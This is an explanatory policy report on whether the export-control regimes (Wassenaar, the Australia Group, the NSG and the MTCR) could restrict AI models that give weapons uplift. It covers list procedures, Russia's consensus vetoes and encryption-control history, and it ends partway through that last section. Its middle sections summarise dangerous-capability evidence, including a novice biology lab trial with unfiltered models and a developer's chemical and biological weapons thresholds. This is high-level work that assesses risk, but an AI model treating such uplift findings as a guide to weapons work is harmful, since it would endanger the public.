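# Export-control regimes as a means of limiting AI help with weapons development

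## The four regimes and the AI assistance they would have to limit

Export controls are national laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Officials consider an exporter's request to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use, then grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Most traded goods need no licence, but weapons and many dual-use items do. Dual-use items have both civilian and military or weapons uses. A fermenter, for example, could be used in a vaccine plant or a germ-weapons programme.

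Refusing to export a sensitive item achieves little if a supplier in another country sells it instead. Supplier states have therefore formed four informal groups, the export-control regimes. The members of each regime agree on a control list of sensitive items, and each member then requires a licence to export those items under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use items, the Australia Group chemical and biological weapons, the Nuclear Suppliers Group nuclear weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime missiles. Members' commitments are political. Participants in the Australia Group, for instance, take on no legally binding obligations, and the group's effect depends on what each government does at home.

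AI developers now sell, and sometimes publish, models that can advise on laboratory technique, design proteins or carry out long series of computer tasks. Weapons uplift is any ability to develop weapons that a person or state gains from such a model and would otherwise lack. Whether the regimes could restrict its supply depends partly on how export controls work, and partly on how much uplift there is and who receives it.

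### From a list entry to a licensing decision

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) lists the guidance set of a large rocket in its Annex, the regime's control list, under Category I. This category covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, their main subsystems, and the related software and technology. The regime's members, called partners, decide by consensus, so the entry exists because no partner objected to it. The entry binds exporters only when a partner writes it into national regulations. Once France does so, for example, a French firm has to apply to the French authorities before shipping the guidance set to a foreign buyer.

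The officials who receive the application work from the Guidelines, the partners' common export policy. For Category I items, the policy is a strong presumption of denial whatever the buyer's purpose, and governments rarely grant licences. A less sensitive component would fall in Category II, where the officials would weigh the proliferation risk case by case and would presume denial only if they judged that the buyer wanted the component for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If another partner has already refused to export the item and has notified the group, France must consult that partner before considering the sale. France makes the final decision alone. The MTCR has no provisions for verifying compliance, and partners raise questions about one another's conduct bilaterally.

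The other regimes also leave licensing decisions to their member states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not decide licence applications collectively, and according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, each participating state bears sole responsibility for granting or refusing a transfer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security turns regime decisions into dual-use rules. For example, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743* of the country's export regulations lists the Wassenaar states, including Russia.

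An AI model would first have to get through the discussions that decide which items go on a control list. For dual-use goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group starts by asking whether proliferators have sought the item and whether governments can feasibly control it. It then considers how many suppliers exist, how easily buyers can find the item and how much of its use is non-nuclear. It also wants entries to be narrow and technically exact. Advanced AI models have fairly few suppliers, which would favor listing them, but nearly all their use is civilian, which would weigh heavily against it.

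### Unlisted items and exports without a shipment

Weapons programmes have exploited gaps in export-control lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group drew up its dual-use list in 1991 and 1992, after it became apparent that a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons had pursued a secret bomb programme. Much of that programme's effort had gone into buying unlisted dual-use items and using them to build listed equipment.

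Adding items to a control list closes only the gaps that someone has noticed. The MTCR partners therefore agreed in 2003, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, that every member should also have a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or is told by its government, that they may contribute to a weapons programme. The nuclear version applies even if only part of the item is intended for a nuclear explosive activity.

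In principle, a catch-all control could cover an AI model immediately, without a new list entry or consensus among dozens of governments. But the duty arises only if the exporter knows that the recipient works for a weapons programme, or the government has warned it. A maker of vacuum pumps has one buyer to ask about, but a company that answers questions from millions of accounts, or publishes a model for anyone to download, will seldom know this about a particular user.

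A developer exports a model by handing over its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has them can run it. Weights are a file, so no customs officer sees them cross a border. Export-control practitioners call this intangible technology transfer, which covers exports made electronically or in person, such as through a download, an email or a training course. The problem is older than AI models, since engineers have long been able to email a drawing, and the MTCR partners cited the "serious risks and challenges" of such transfers in a message for the regime's 35th anniversary.

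### Who belongs to what

A regime's list binds only the states that have agreed to apply it, so any AI control could cover only member states. The information below comes from the regimes' own pages.

| Regime | Founding year and cause | Weapons covered | Members | United States | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974–75, after a state without recognised nuclear-weapon status exploded a nuclear device | Nuclear weapons | 48 governments | Yes | Yes | Yes (2004) | No |
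| Australia Group | 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with materials from legitimate trade | Chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the European Union | Yes | No | No | Yes (2018) |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987, in response to the spread of nuclear weapons and the missiles to deliver them | Rockets and drones able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 35 countries | Yes | Yes (1995) | No | Yes (2016) |
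| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996, to replace a Cold War committee | Conventional arms, with related dual-use items | 42 countries | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (2017) |

The founding date of the Nuclear Suppliers Group is slightly uncertain. The group's *Participants* page lists seven governments as joining in 1974, but its answers to common questions put its origin in 1975. Those answers also don't name the state whose 1974 nuclear explosion led to the group's creation. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, from the National Security Archive, shows that it was India. India is still not a member of the group, but it has since joined the other three regimes. The Embassy of India in Tokyo's *India Joins the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) gives 8 December 2017 as the date India joined that regime, and India joined the Australia Group six weeks later.

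The Australia Group is the most awkward of the four regimes for AI, because most of the published evidence on AI uplift concerns the chemical and biological weapons it covers, but neither Russia nor China is a member. The group's *History* page traces it to 1984, when United Nations investigators found that Iraq had bought some of the ingredients of its chemical weapons through ordinary commerce. The group added biological agents to its lists in the early 1990s. Russia and China are absent from the full list of members in the press release welcoming India (Australia Group, 2018), and India was still the newest member in July 2025 (Australia Group, 2025), so neither has joined since. States can follow a regime's rules without being members, and the MTCR's *Membership* page lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents, but nobody can make them comply.

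Wassenaar has the broadest dual-use list. It inherited much of its approach from the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western states restricted exports to the Soviet Union and the Eastern bloc. That purpose lapsed after the Soviet collapse. The American and Russian presidents agreed in Vancouver in April 1993 to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high-technology markets, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* page. That November, CoCom's 17 members decided to dissolve it. CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, but its members kept applying its lists while they negotiated a successor. They admitted Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia in September 1995. A first plenary in April 1996 broke off without consensus, and 33 founding states settled the terms that July, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's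 own account.

Russia, once a target of CoCom, helped found its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, points out that Wassenaar is not aimed at any region or group of states. Its members cannot veto one another's exports, but decisions about the control lists require consensus, so any one member, including Russia, can block a new entry.

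### Advice, design and execution

An AI system could help a weapons maker in several ways, which call for different controls. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, gives advice. It can explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed, but the user still does the work. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. It produces candidates, such as genetic sequences, that somebody has to judge, make and test, so people with training stand to gain most from it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, such as running software, searching databases and analysing the results. If connected to automated equipment, it might do some of the laboratory work that the user would otherwise have to do.

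The regimes divide their work by type of weapon, which suits some AI systems better than others. A biological design tool clearly belongs under the Australia Group. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* describes the group's controls as covering technologies and knowledge as well as chemicals, biological agents and equipment. A general-purpose model fits none of the four regimes neatly, because the same model can answer questions about virology, rocketry and metallurgy. Perhaps the most likely place for it is Wassenaar's dual-use list, which has categories for computers and information security. Several of the regimes' lists also already contain software entries that drafters could build on.

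These kinds of system are also becoming harder to tell apart. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic published with the models on 1 September, covers a single general-purpose model in two configurations. Anthropic tested the model on designing RNA sequences and found that it led on most of the company's internal and partner life-science benchmarks, including protein design. Some of its largest gains were in computer use and long agentic work. An entry limited to specialised design tools would miss a model like this, and broadening the entry to include it would mean controlling a product that offices use for spreadsheets.

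### What happened when novices had AI help in a laboratory

Advice is the only kind of AI assistance that has been tested in a large laboratory experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave them the use of an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to work with the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests.

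The tasks together modelled viral reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants worked with a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main endpoint was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

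Unlike the main endpoint, the secondary results leaned toward the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of conventional statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. The AI group also had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range extends from a mild hindrance to more than a doubling of the likelihood of success.

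The null result on the main endpoint is weaker evidence than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper end of the pooled estimate is probably more informative, and it makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users. The transcripts show that in the DNA task the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents, errors that novices would have had trouble noticing, which may partly explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

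Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, the stages at which the Australia Group's existing controls on biological agents and equipment take effect. They also did not combine the separate tasks into one project. The models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and they name newer biology-specific systems, such as Biomni Lab, and links to laboratory automation as possible sources of greater help. The trial provides almost no evidence about design tools and AI agents, and none about how much AI helps trained scientists.

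### Anthropic's findings about its own models

Much of the public evidence on 2026 models comes from their developers. Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the September card, a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

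In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 within CB-1 and below CB-2. It considered the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to offer limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to make chemical or biological weapons. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 within CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty, as it had for Mythos 5.

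These classifications contradict the Boston trial less directly than they may seem to, because the models are about a year apart and a threshold for what a model could do for somebody differs from a count of how many novices finished. But nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model, so the conclusion that help went from limited in 2025 to meaningful in 2026 depends heavily on the assessment of Anthropic, which ran most of its evaluations in-house.

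The CB-2 judgment is the more fragile of the two, as outsiders have said. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* system card urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, enlarge its trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers know, Anthropic last introduced a new automated CB-2 test in May 2026. Their requests seem reasonable given how close to the CB-2 threshold Anthropic places its own models. The CB thresholds also cover only chemical and biological weapons, so, like the trial, they give the nuclear and missile regimes no information to use.

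Export controls developed in response to state weapons programmes, which have staff, money and procurement networks. Anthropic's remark about well-resourced actors therefore matters more here than how undergraduates perform in laboratory work, but it is also the claim that has been least tested publicly.

### What a licence duty leaves alone

Export controls regulate transfers to foreign destinations or foreign persons, but not the development or most domestic use of a technology. Even if every regime had listed general-purpose AI models in 2025, the companies could still have trained them, and the American participants in the Boston trial could still have used them. Use by foreign participants might have raised a legal question, because US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export.

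An export that requires a licence can also still be approved. The MTCR Guidelines ban only the export of production facilities for Category I items outright, and even a complete long-range rocket can in theory be licensed. Wassenaar's founding document states that the arrangement "will not impede bona fide civil transactions", as a World Trade Organization (WTO) publication notes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that almost all refusals in the nuclear field have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside international safeguards.

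Officials would presumably treat a listed AI model the same way. Its developer could keep selling it to hospitals and banks abroad, with paperwork, while officials concentrated on a few destinations and buyers. That might slow a foreign weapons programme. Export controls would not cover a person who plans an attack at home using a model that runs in the same country, because nothing is exported. Only the developer's safeguards and domestic law apply in that case.

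## How the regimes take decisions, and how Russia has used its veto

An exporter needs a licence for an AI model only after a government has proposed a list entry and the other members of a regime have accepted it. The regimes decide by consensus, so Russia can block entries in the three it belongs to, which are Wassenaar, the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American and European officials have accused it of using this power to keep new technologies off Wassenaar's list. These technologies include the advanced computing chips on which developers train AI models.

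### From a national proposal to national law

Wassenaar handles most of the list changes, receiving around 60 proposals in a typical year, and has the most elaborate procedure. *Revising export control lists* (2018) describes the procedure in detail, as it stood around 2013. A defence ministry, an intelligence agency, a licensing officer or a company may suggest a new entry, but only a state can submit a proposal.

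The proposing government fills in a form with thirteen sections. It gives the exact wording it wants and a technical justification. In 2007, for example, a government that wanted to change the entry on fibre lasers argued that they were light, small and efficient enough to make a portable weapon for dazzling people. The government must also show that the item meets the selection criteria for dual-use goods:

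- The item is a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities.
- Buyers cannot easily get it from states outside the arrangement.
- Governments can control its export in practice.
- No other regime already controls it.
- Drafters can specify it clearly and objectively.

A proposal to control AI would have difficulty meeting several of these criteria. The first concerns military capabilities, so evidence that a chatbot helps novices grow a virus might not count. The case on availability would be weaker if a company in China, which is not a member, offered a comparable model. And if a government proposed listing biological design tools, other members might respond that the tools belong on the Australia Group's lists.

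The proposing government usually uploads the form to a secure system in early March. Technical delegates from the member states then discuss it in the Experts Group, which holds two formal sessions a year, usually two weeks each, and meets informally in between. Smaller working groups take on the difficult proposals, and other states may offer counter-proposals. At the end of the first session, the group polls every state on every proposal. Governments negotiate wording and thresholds over the summer, often bilaterally. If every state accepts a text at the autumn session, it goes to the plenary.

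The Wassenaar plenary lasts two days, usually in the first week of December, and most of the officials who attend have taken no part in the technical talks. The Experts Group so tries to settle political disputes beforehand, so that no state has to refuse a change openly. A delegation can veto a proposal in September by withholding its agreement, without having to vote against it in December.

If the Experts Group does not agree on a proposal, the members either drop it or return to it the next year. By an unspoken rule, a proposal can remain under discussion for three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw and reformulate it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, similarly says in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* that adding a new technology to the list can take up to three years.

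National law adds a further delay. Wassenaar published its latest lists on 5 December 2025, a day after that year's plenary closed (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025). Changes take effect at once in countries that apply the Wassenaar lists directly, but other countries need almost a year to translate the text and fit it into their own lists. The European Union is among the slower ones, partly because its Parliament and member governments each have at least two months to object. Its update incorporating the 2025 decisions took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*.

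On that timetable, an AI proposal filed in March 2027 could pass the plenary in December 2027 at the earliest and reach EU law in late 2028. If it needed all three years, it would reach EU law in late 2030. By comparison, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor less than three months later. Wassenaar had the same problem in the 1990s, when a new limit on computer performance took about two years to get from proposal to national law. Computers were likely to double in performance in that time, so delegates had to guess where to set the limit.

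For fast-moving fields, delegates can attach a validity note to an entry, which makes it expire on a set date unless the members renew it. They have used validity notes when the text had to change immediately, before anyone had time to study the effects. Such notes might suit AI, but if renewal also needs consensus, a single member could block it and the entry would lapse.

Even when members agree on a list entry, it may have less effect in Russia than in other member states. According to *Revising export control lists*, Russia and Ukraine treated the dual-use list as a reference list rather than a control list.

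### The missile and nuclear procedures

The MTCR has no secretariat, so the French foreign ministry circulates proposals among the partners, usually between a few and a dozen a year. Experts discuss them at a technical meeting, where the chair asks each partner for one of three positions: support, a "study reserve" or a "reserve". A proposal that everyone supports goes to the plenary for a formal decision. One that has not reached consensus after two years of discussion cannot be offered again, so the sponsor of an AI entry would have to choose carefully when to propose it.

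The Nuclear Suppliers Group changed its lists only occasionally and ad hoc until 2010, when it began a full review. It had no standard proposal form before then. The new form required governments to describe an item's non-nuclear uses and the effect of a control on non-nuclear trade, and to support their reasoning with outside scientific evidence. The technical group held nine official meetings of about a week each and considered about 120 proposals. By 2013 the members had approved 54 of them. Participants described an unusual willingness to understand one another's proposals, and commercial interests never prevented agreement.

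Nearly half of the proposals passed in a group that included both Russia and China. But the review took three years and happened before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Most of the proposals also modified existing entries, whereas an AI entry would probably be a new one in a field that the group has never covered.

### The arithmetic of consensus

A rough calculation shows how hard consensus is on new proposals even when nearly everybody favours them. Suppose that each of *n* members objects to a proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the present membership of the three regimes that include Russia, this gives:

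| Chance that each member objects | MTCR (35 members) | Wassenaar (42 members) | Nuclear Suppliers Group (48 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% pass | 66% pass | 62% pass |
| 2% | 49% pass | 43% pass | 38% pass |
| 5% | 17% pass | 12% pass | 9% pass |

At 5%, an average of about two Wassenaar members would object to any given proposal, and 88% of proposals would fail.

The formula assumes, for illustration only, that members object independently. In practice, governments consult their allies, so objections tend to cluster, which makes it more likely that nobody objects for the same average rate of objection. Some members, such as Latvia and Malta, have rarely sent anyone to the Experts Group. The formula also ignores the fact that sponsors rewrite proposals to win over objectors. As a loose check, the nuclear review approved 45% of proposals when the group had 46 members, which is the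 rate the formula would give if each member objected about 1.7% of the time. Some of the rejected proposals may have failed for reasons other than an objection, so the true figure could be lower.

One determined member makes far more difference than a slight rise in reluctance among all members. If each of Wassenaar's 42 members independently objects 2% of the time, a proposal has a 43% chance of passing. If one of them instead objects half the time, the chance falls to 22%, and if that member always objects, nothing passes.

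### What Russia appears to have blocked

Outsiders cannot directly check which members objected to which proposals. Wassenaar members keep their deliberations "in strict confidence", according to the arrangement's secretariat in its chapter for the WTO, and the plenary chairs' public statements cover only what the members agreed. The evidence that Russia blocked proposals therefore comes from officials of other member states and from the controls those states later adopted on their own.

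The earliest detailed reports concern quantum technology. *The multilateral export control regimes*, a 2023 survey by Brockmann and Héau for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states that Russia had "reportedly" blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies. It cites a public conversation with Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. The survey also records that the Netherlands planned to propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, and that the Dutch trade minister thought Russia might block them. This was a forecast, so it isn't by itself evidence of a veto.

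European officials became more direct about Russia's role. In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. That May its top trade official, Valdis Dombrovskis, referred on the record to controls that the members had agreed but whose "formal adoption is blocked by Russia", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). By 2026 SIPRI had also dropped its "reportedly". The summary of its *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, states that several additions to the Wassenaar list failed because of a Russian veto.

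WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the items covered in a briefing from the European Parliament's research service included quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits. The EU's own list can serve as a cross-check, because in 2025 the Commission created a separate series of entries for items that the member states had agreed to control without a Wassenaar decision, including quantum computers and chips with very high computing performance.

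Some longer lists of items that Russia is said to have vetoed may include items it did not block. Holland High Tech, a Dutch technology organisation, describes the EU's 2025 additions as a response to repeated Russian vetoes and includes peptide synthesisers among them. These machines make short chains of amino acids, which suggests they fall under the Australia Group, where Russia has no vote. The EU update included both items that a regime had approved and items that none had, so the additions can't all be the result of Russian vetoes.

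Most of the people who blame Russia work for governments in open dispute with it. Still, the claim that a small minority blocked consensus on these proposals seems well supported. By CSIS's count, eleven countries besides the United States had implemented or announced similar controls on some emerging technologies by late 2024. They are unlikely to have objected in Vienna to controls they were adopting at home. It is less certain that Russia was always the only objector, since the positions of most other members are unknown. Some could have kept quiet because they expected Russia to object.

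Russia has also obstructed the running of the regimes. According to Brockmann and Héau, it prevented agreement on chairs and public statements, and it seemed to accept very few countries as chair. Brazil ended up chairing the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group during overlapping periods. Neither group agreed on a public statement after its plenary in 2022 or 2023. The MTCR had still issued one after its October 2021 plenary, which Russia hosted in Sochi and the Russian diplomat Grigory Mashkov chaired (MTCR 2021).

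### Closed doors in both directions

New members need the consent of all existing ones, and Wassenaar has admitted nobody since India in 2017. Montenegro, a NATO member and EU candidate, began trying to join around 2015. In a government document, Montenegro says that it meets the conditions but that Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time". Radio Free Europe reported this in an article carried by The Geopost as *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The Russian embassy did not answer Radio Free Europe's questions.

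Albania's application has also stalled. The European Commission attributes this to "one of the participating countries" without naming it, and the Albanian embassy would not say whether it was Russia. Serbia is also waiting, according to a military analyst quoted in the article. At each plenary from 2022 to 2025, the members only reviewed the progress of the applications.

Each new member would also add a potential veto. By the formula above, admitting three more states that each object 2% of the time would lower a proposal's chance of passing from 43% to 40%. That drop is small enough to accept if the new members produce or trade in sensitive goods.

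Removing a member is even harder. Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and CSIS points out that expelling Russia would require the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. CSIS also doubts that Russia would leave voluntarily, because membership supports its international standing and gives it a say over the lists. Trying to force Russia out could drive away other members who dislike the precedent. International bodies have very rarely removed a member. CSIS cites as an example the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

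The remaining members could dissolve Wassenaar and start again without Russia. CoCom's members replaced CoCom in much the same way, but they were fewer and broadly allied. Many countries now base their laws on Wassenaar's lists, and some non-members, such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, have adopted similar controls. Governments unhappy with the veto have mostly kept the arrangement and matched their controls with one another outside it.

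### Russia's own view

Russia does not appear to have explained publicly why it rejected any particular entry. CSIS quotes its general aims in Wassenaar, which are to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it" and to veto proposals that could "harm its economic or security interests". The first aim has support in the founding document, which singles out no state. Most of the members now restrict trade with Russia as a matter of policy, so a Russian diplomat could argue that those members, rather than Russia, have abandoned the original terms.

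Russia has also attacked Western trade restrictions as a whole. Its 2025 *National Statement* to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons linked sanctions to deaths in developing countries and called statements about export control mechanisms "just a smokescreen" for what it described as neocolonial economic methods. The speech is weak evidence of how Russia decides on a list entry in Vienna, because it was aimed at sanctions and given in a different forum. But it suggests that Russia would be suspicious of a Western proposal on AI from the outset.

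Russia was not always so hostile. Its Foreign Ministry gave a positive assessment of the plenary in the mid-2000s that admitted Slovenia and approved changes to the lists. But Russia had commercial objections well before the war. At an earlier plenary, Russia and France blocked an American and British plan to make members report more kinds of arms transfers, including transfers of transport helicopters and refuelling aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *Divisions Still Impede Wassenaar Export Control Regime at Plenary* reports that, according to a US official, Russia saw the plan as a way to limit its exports and deny it markets.

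Other countries have also used the consensus rule for political purposes. *Revising export control lists* notes that, before 2014, several states had vetoed all list changes in a given year to make a larger point. Since 2022, however, Russia, a large member, has been in lasting conflict with most of the others, so it is less likely to drop its objections after a year of negotiation.

Russia's reason for blocking an entry isn't entirely obvious, since states that want one can usually restrict their own exports anyway. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech* argues that Russia is protecting itself from broader sanctions on emerging technologies. This explanation is plausible mainly for indirect trade. A common entry would require more governments to check shipments to third countries, which can re-export goods to Russia.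 A veto leaves some supplier states without a control and forces the rest to coordinate one by one.

### Selective blocking, not paralysis

The Bulletin article also claims that Russia has prevented updates to Wassenaar since 2022, and that the regime could agree on no significant additions in 2023 or 2024. But the members changed the lists at every plenary. The results below come from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) and the chairs' corresponding statements for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

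| Plenary | New controls | Some updated or clarified entries | Entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | High-performance computers; certain lasers; equipment for jamming satellite navigation | None reported |
| November 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | High-performance electronics; encryption; lawful interception of communications | None reported |
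| December 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for producing metal alloy powders | Directed-energy weapons; substrates for making semiconductors | None reported |
| December 2025 | None reported | Lasers; imaging sensors and cameras; seabed surveying equipment; ceramic composites | Certain temperature sensors; underwater vision and light systems |

Russia has therefore not prevented all updates. The Bulletin has a stronger case that the additions were minor, though that is a matter of judgment. Controls on submarine motors and metal powders matter to specialists, but they are much narrower than controls on quantum computers. Accepted and stalled proposals can be closely related. In 2024, for example, the members accepted a control on technology for producing the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printers, while a proposal on the printers themselves had stalled, according to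 the Bulletin.

The results of the 2025 plenary look the least substantial of the four. The chair reported new controls in each of the previous three years, but only updates, clarifications and removals in 2025. An "update" can still widen a control, however. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the EU's 2026 additions included ceramic composites reinforced with the mineral mullite, which may well be the change to ceramic composites that the Wassenaar chair reported. One year is also not enough to establish a decline.

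The other regimes have also kept working. In 2023 the Nuclear Suppliers Group failed to agree on a public statement, but its members added controls on new processes for making heavy water, which some reactors use, and narrowed several other entries. SIPRI found that the regimes were again able to make small list changes in 2025. The MTCR may have done the least, since the Brussels Times names only the other three regimes as sources of the 2025 decisions behind the EU's new list.

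Russia's delegates seem to let through a good deal of technical maintenance and some additions with a clear military function. The proposals that officials describe as blocked are mostly about new technologies with large civilian markets, in which the United States and its allies are trying to keep their lead. This pattern fits a state that objects to specific losses better than one that wants to halt the system.

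### How an AI entry would probably fare

The public record of Wassenaar's decisions does not mention AI. The term appears in none of the four chairs' statements from 2022 to 2025. György Molnár, who heads the secretariat, described the arrangement's lists to the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty in August 2026. His speech, *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), mentions neither AI nor any deadlock. The members were due to mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary at the December 2026 plenary, but no chair's statement from that meeting appeared to be public by 4 December. The nuclear and missile groups failed to agree on statements in 2022 and 2023, so outsiders lost one of the few ways they could have learned of any discussion of AI in those groups.

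Some governments may have raised AI in private. In late 2024 CSIS described an effort to bring certain critical technologies, such as "highly advanced artificial intelligence applications", into the Wassenaar framework, but did not name the states behind it. In 2025 the Croatian foreign ministry listed AI among the technologies that can serve repression or military purposes. Neither is evidence of a formal proposal, though a failed one would have remained confidential.

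A proposal to add general-purpose AI models to the Wassenaar control list would closely resemble the blocked proposals. The technology is new, its civilian market is huge, American companies are among the leading suppliers, and the United States would be an obvious sponsor. Russia has reportedly refused controls on the advanced chips used to train such models, and it would have little reason to accept controls on the models themselves. It could also object on respectable technical grounds, because models are available from non-members and files are hard to control. Both are weaknesses under the arrangement's own criteria, and delegates from friendlier countries might share these doubts.

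A narrower entry would be more likely to be adopted. Wassenaar's Munitions List covers software, and the drafting guidelines require less technical detail for military items than for dual-use goods. A model built specifically to control or design weapons could go on that list, where Russia has allowed other military products. But such a model is the least likely kind to be sold publicly, and the entry would not cover general-purpose models.

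A specific control may have a better chance in the Nuclear Suppliers Group than in Wassenaar. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, Russia has its own reasons to keep others from acquiring such weapons, and the group agreed to the 2023 additions during the war in Ukraine. A control on software that simulates part of a nuclear explosive, for example, would do very little harm to Russian industry. Russia cannot veto the Australia Group's controls on chemical and biological weapons because it is not a member.

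## What happened when Wassenaar controlled encryption and hacking software

Wassenaar's members have twice controlled software with many civilian users. They took over controls on encryption from CoCom in 1996 and relaxed them considerably within five years. In December 2013 they added controls on tools and know-how for hacking into computers and phones. Four years later they had to rewrite the text because it also covered much of defensive security work. A control on AI models would face the same difficulty, since a model that could help a weapons maker may also help a vaccine researcher.

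### Key length as a dividing line

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, the sender and recipient share one key, a string of binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the method has to try possible keys until one works. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. Officials could therefore sort weak products from strong ones by key length alone.

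| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second | Place in export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | Usually enough for lighter US controls in the mid-1990s |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years | Wassenaar's general threshold since December 1998 |
| 64 bits | About 18 quintillion | 585 years | Wassenaar's limit for mass-market products, 1998 to 2000 |
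| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | About 10<sup>22</sup> years | Above every threshold, so free only under an exemption |

The United States listed strong encryption as a military good until late 1996. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that officials generally moved products with 40-bit keys to the Commerce Department's more lenient dual-use list. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, announced that a machine it had built had found a 56-bit key in less than three days. Wassenaar's members adopted 56 bits as their general threshold that December, so the encryption they freed from control was roughly what a well-funded opponent could already break.

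### The mass-market exemption

CoCom decided in 1991 to allow exports of mass-market and public-domain encryption software, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005). Wassenaar's founders kept both exemptions in a general note on software, but Australia, France, New Zealand, Russia and the United States controlled such software anyway.

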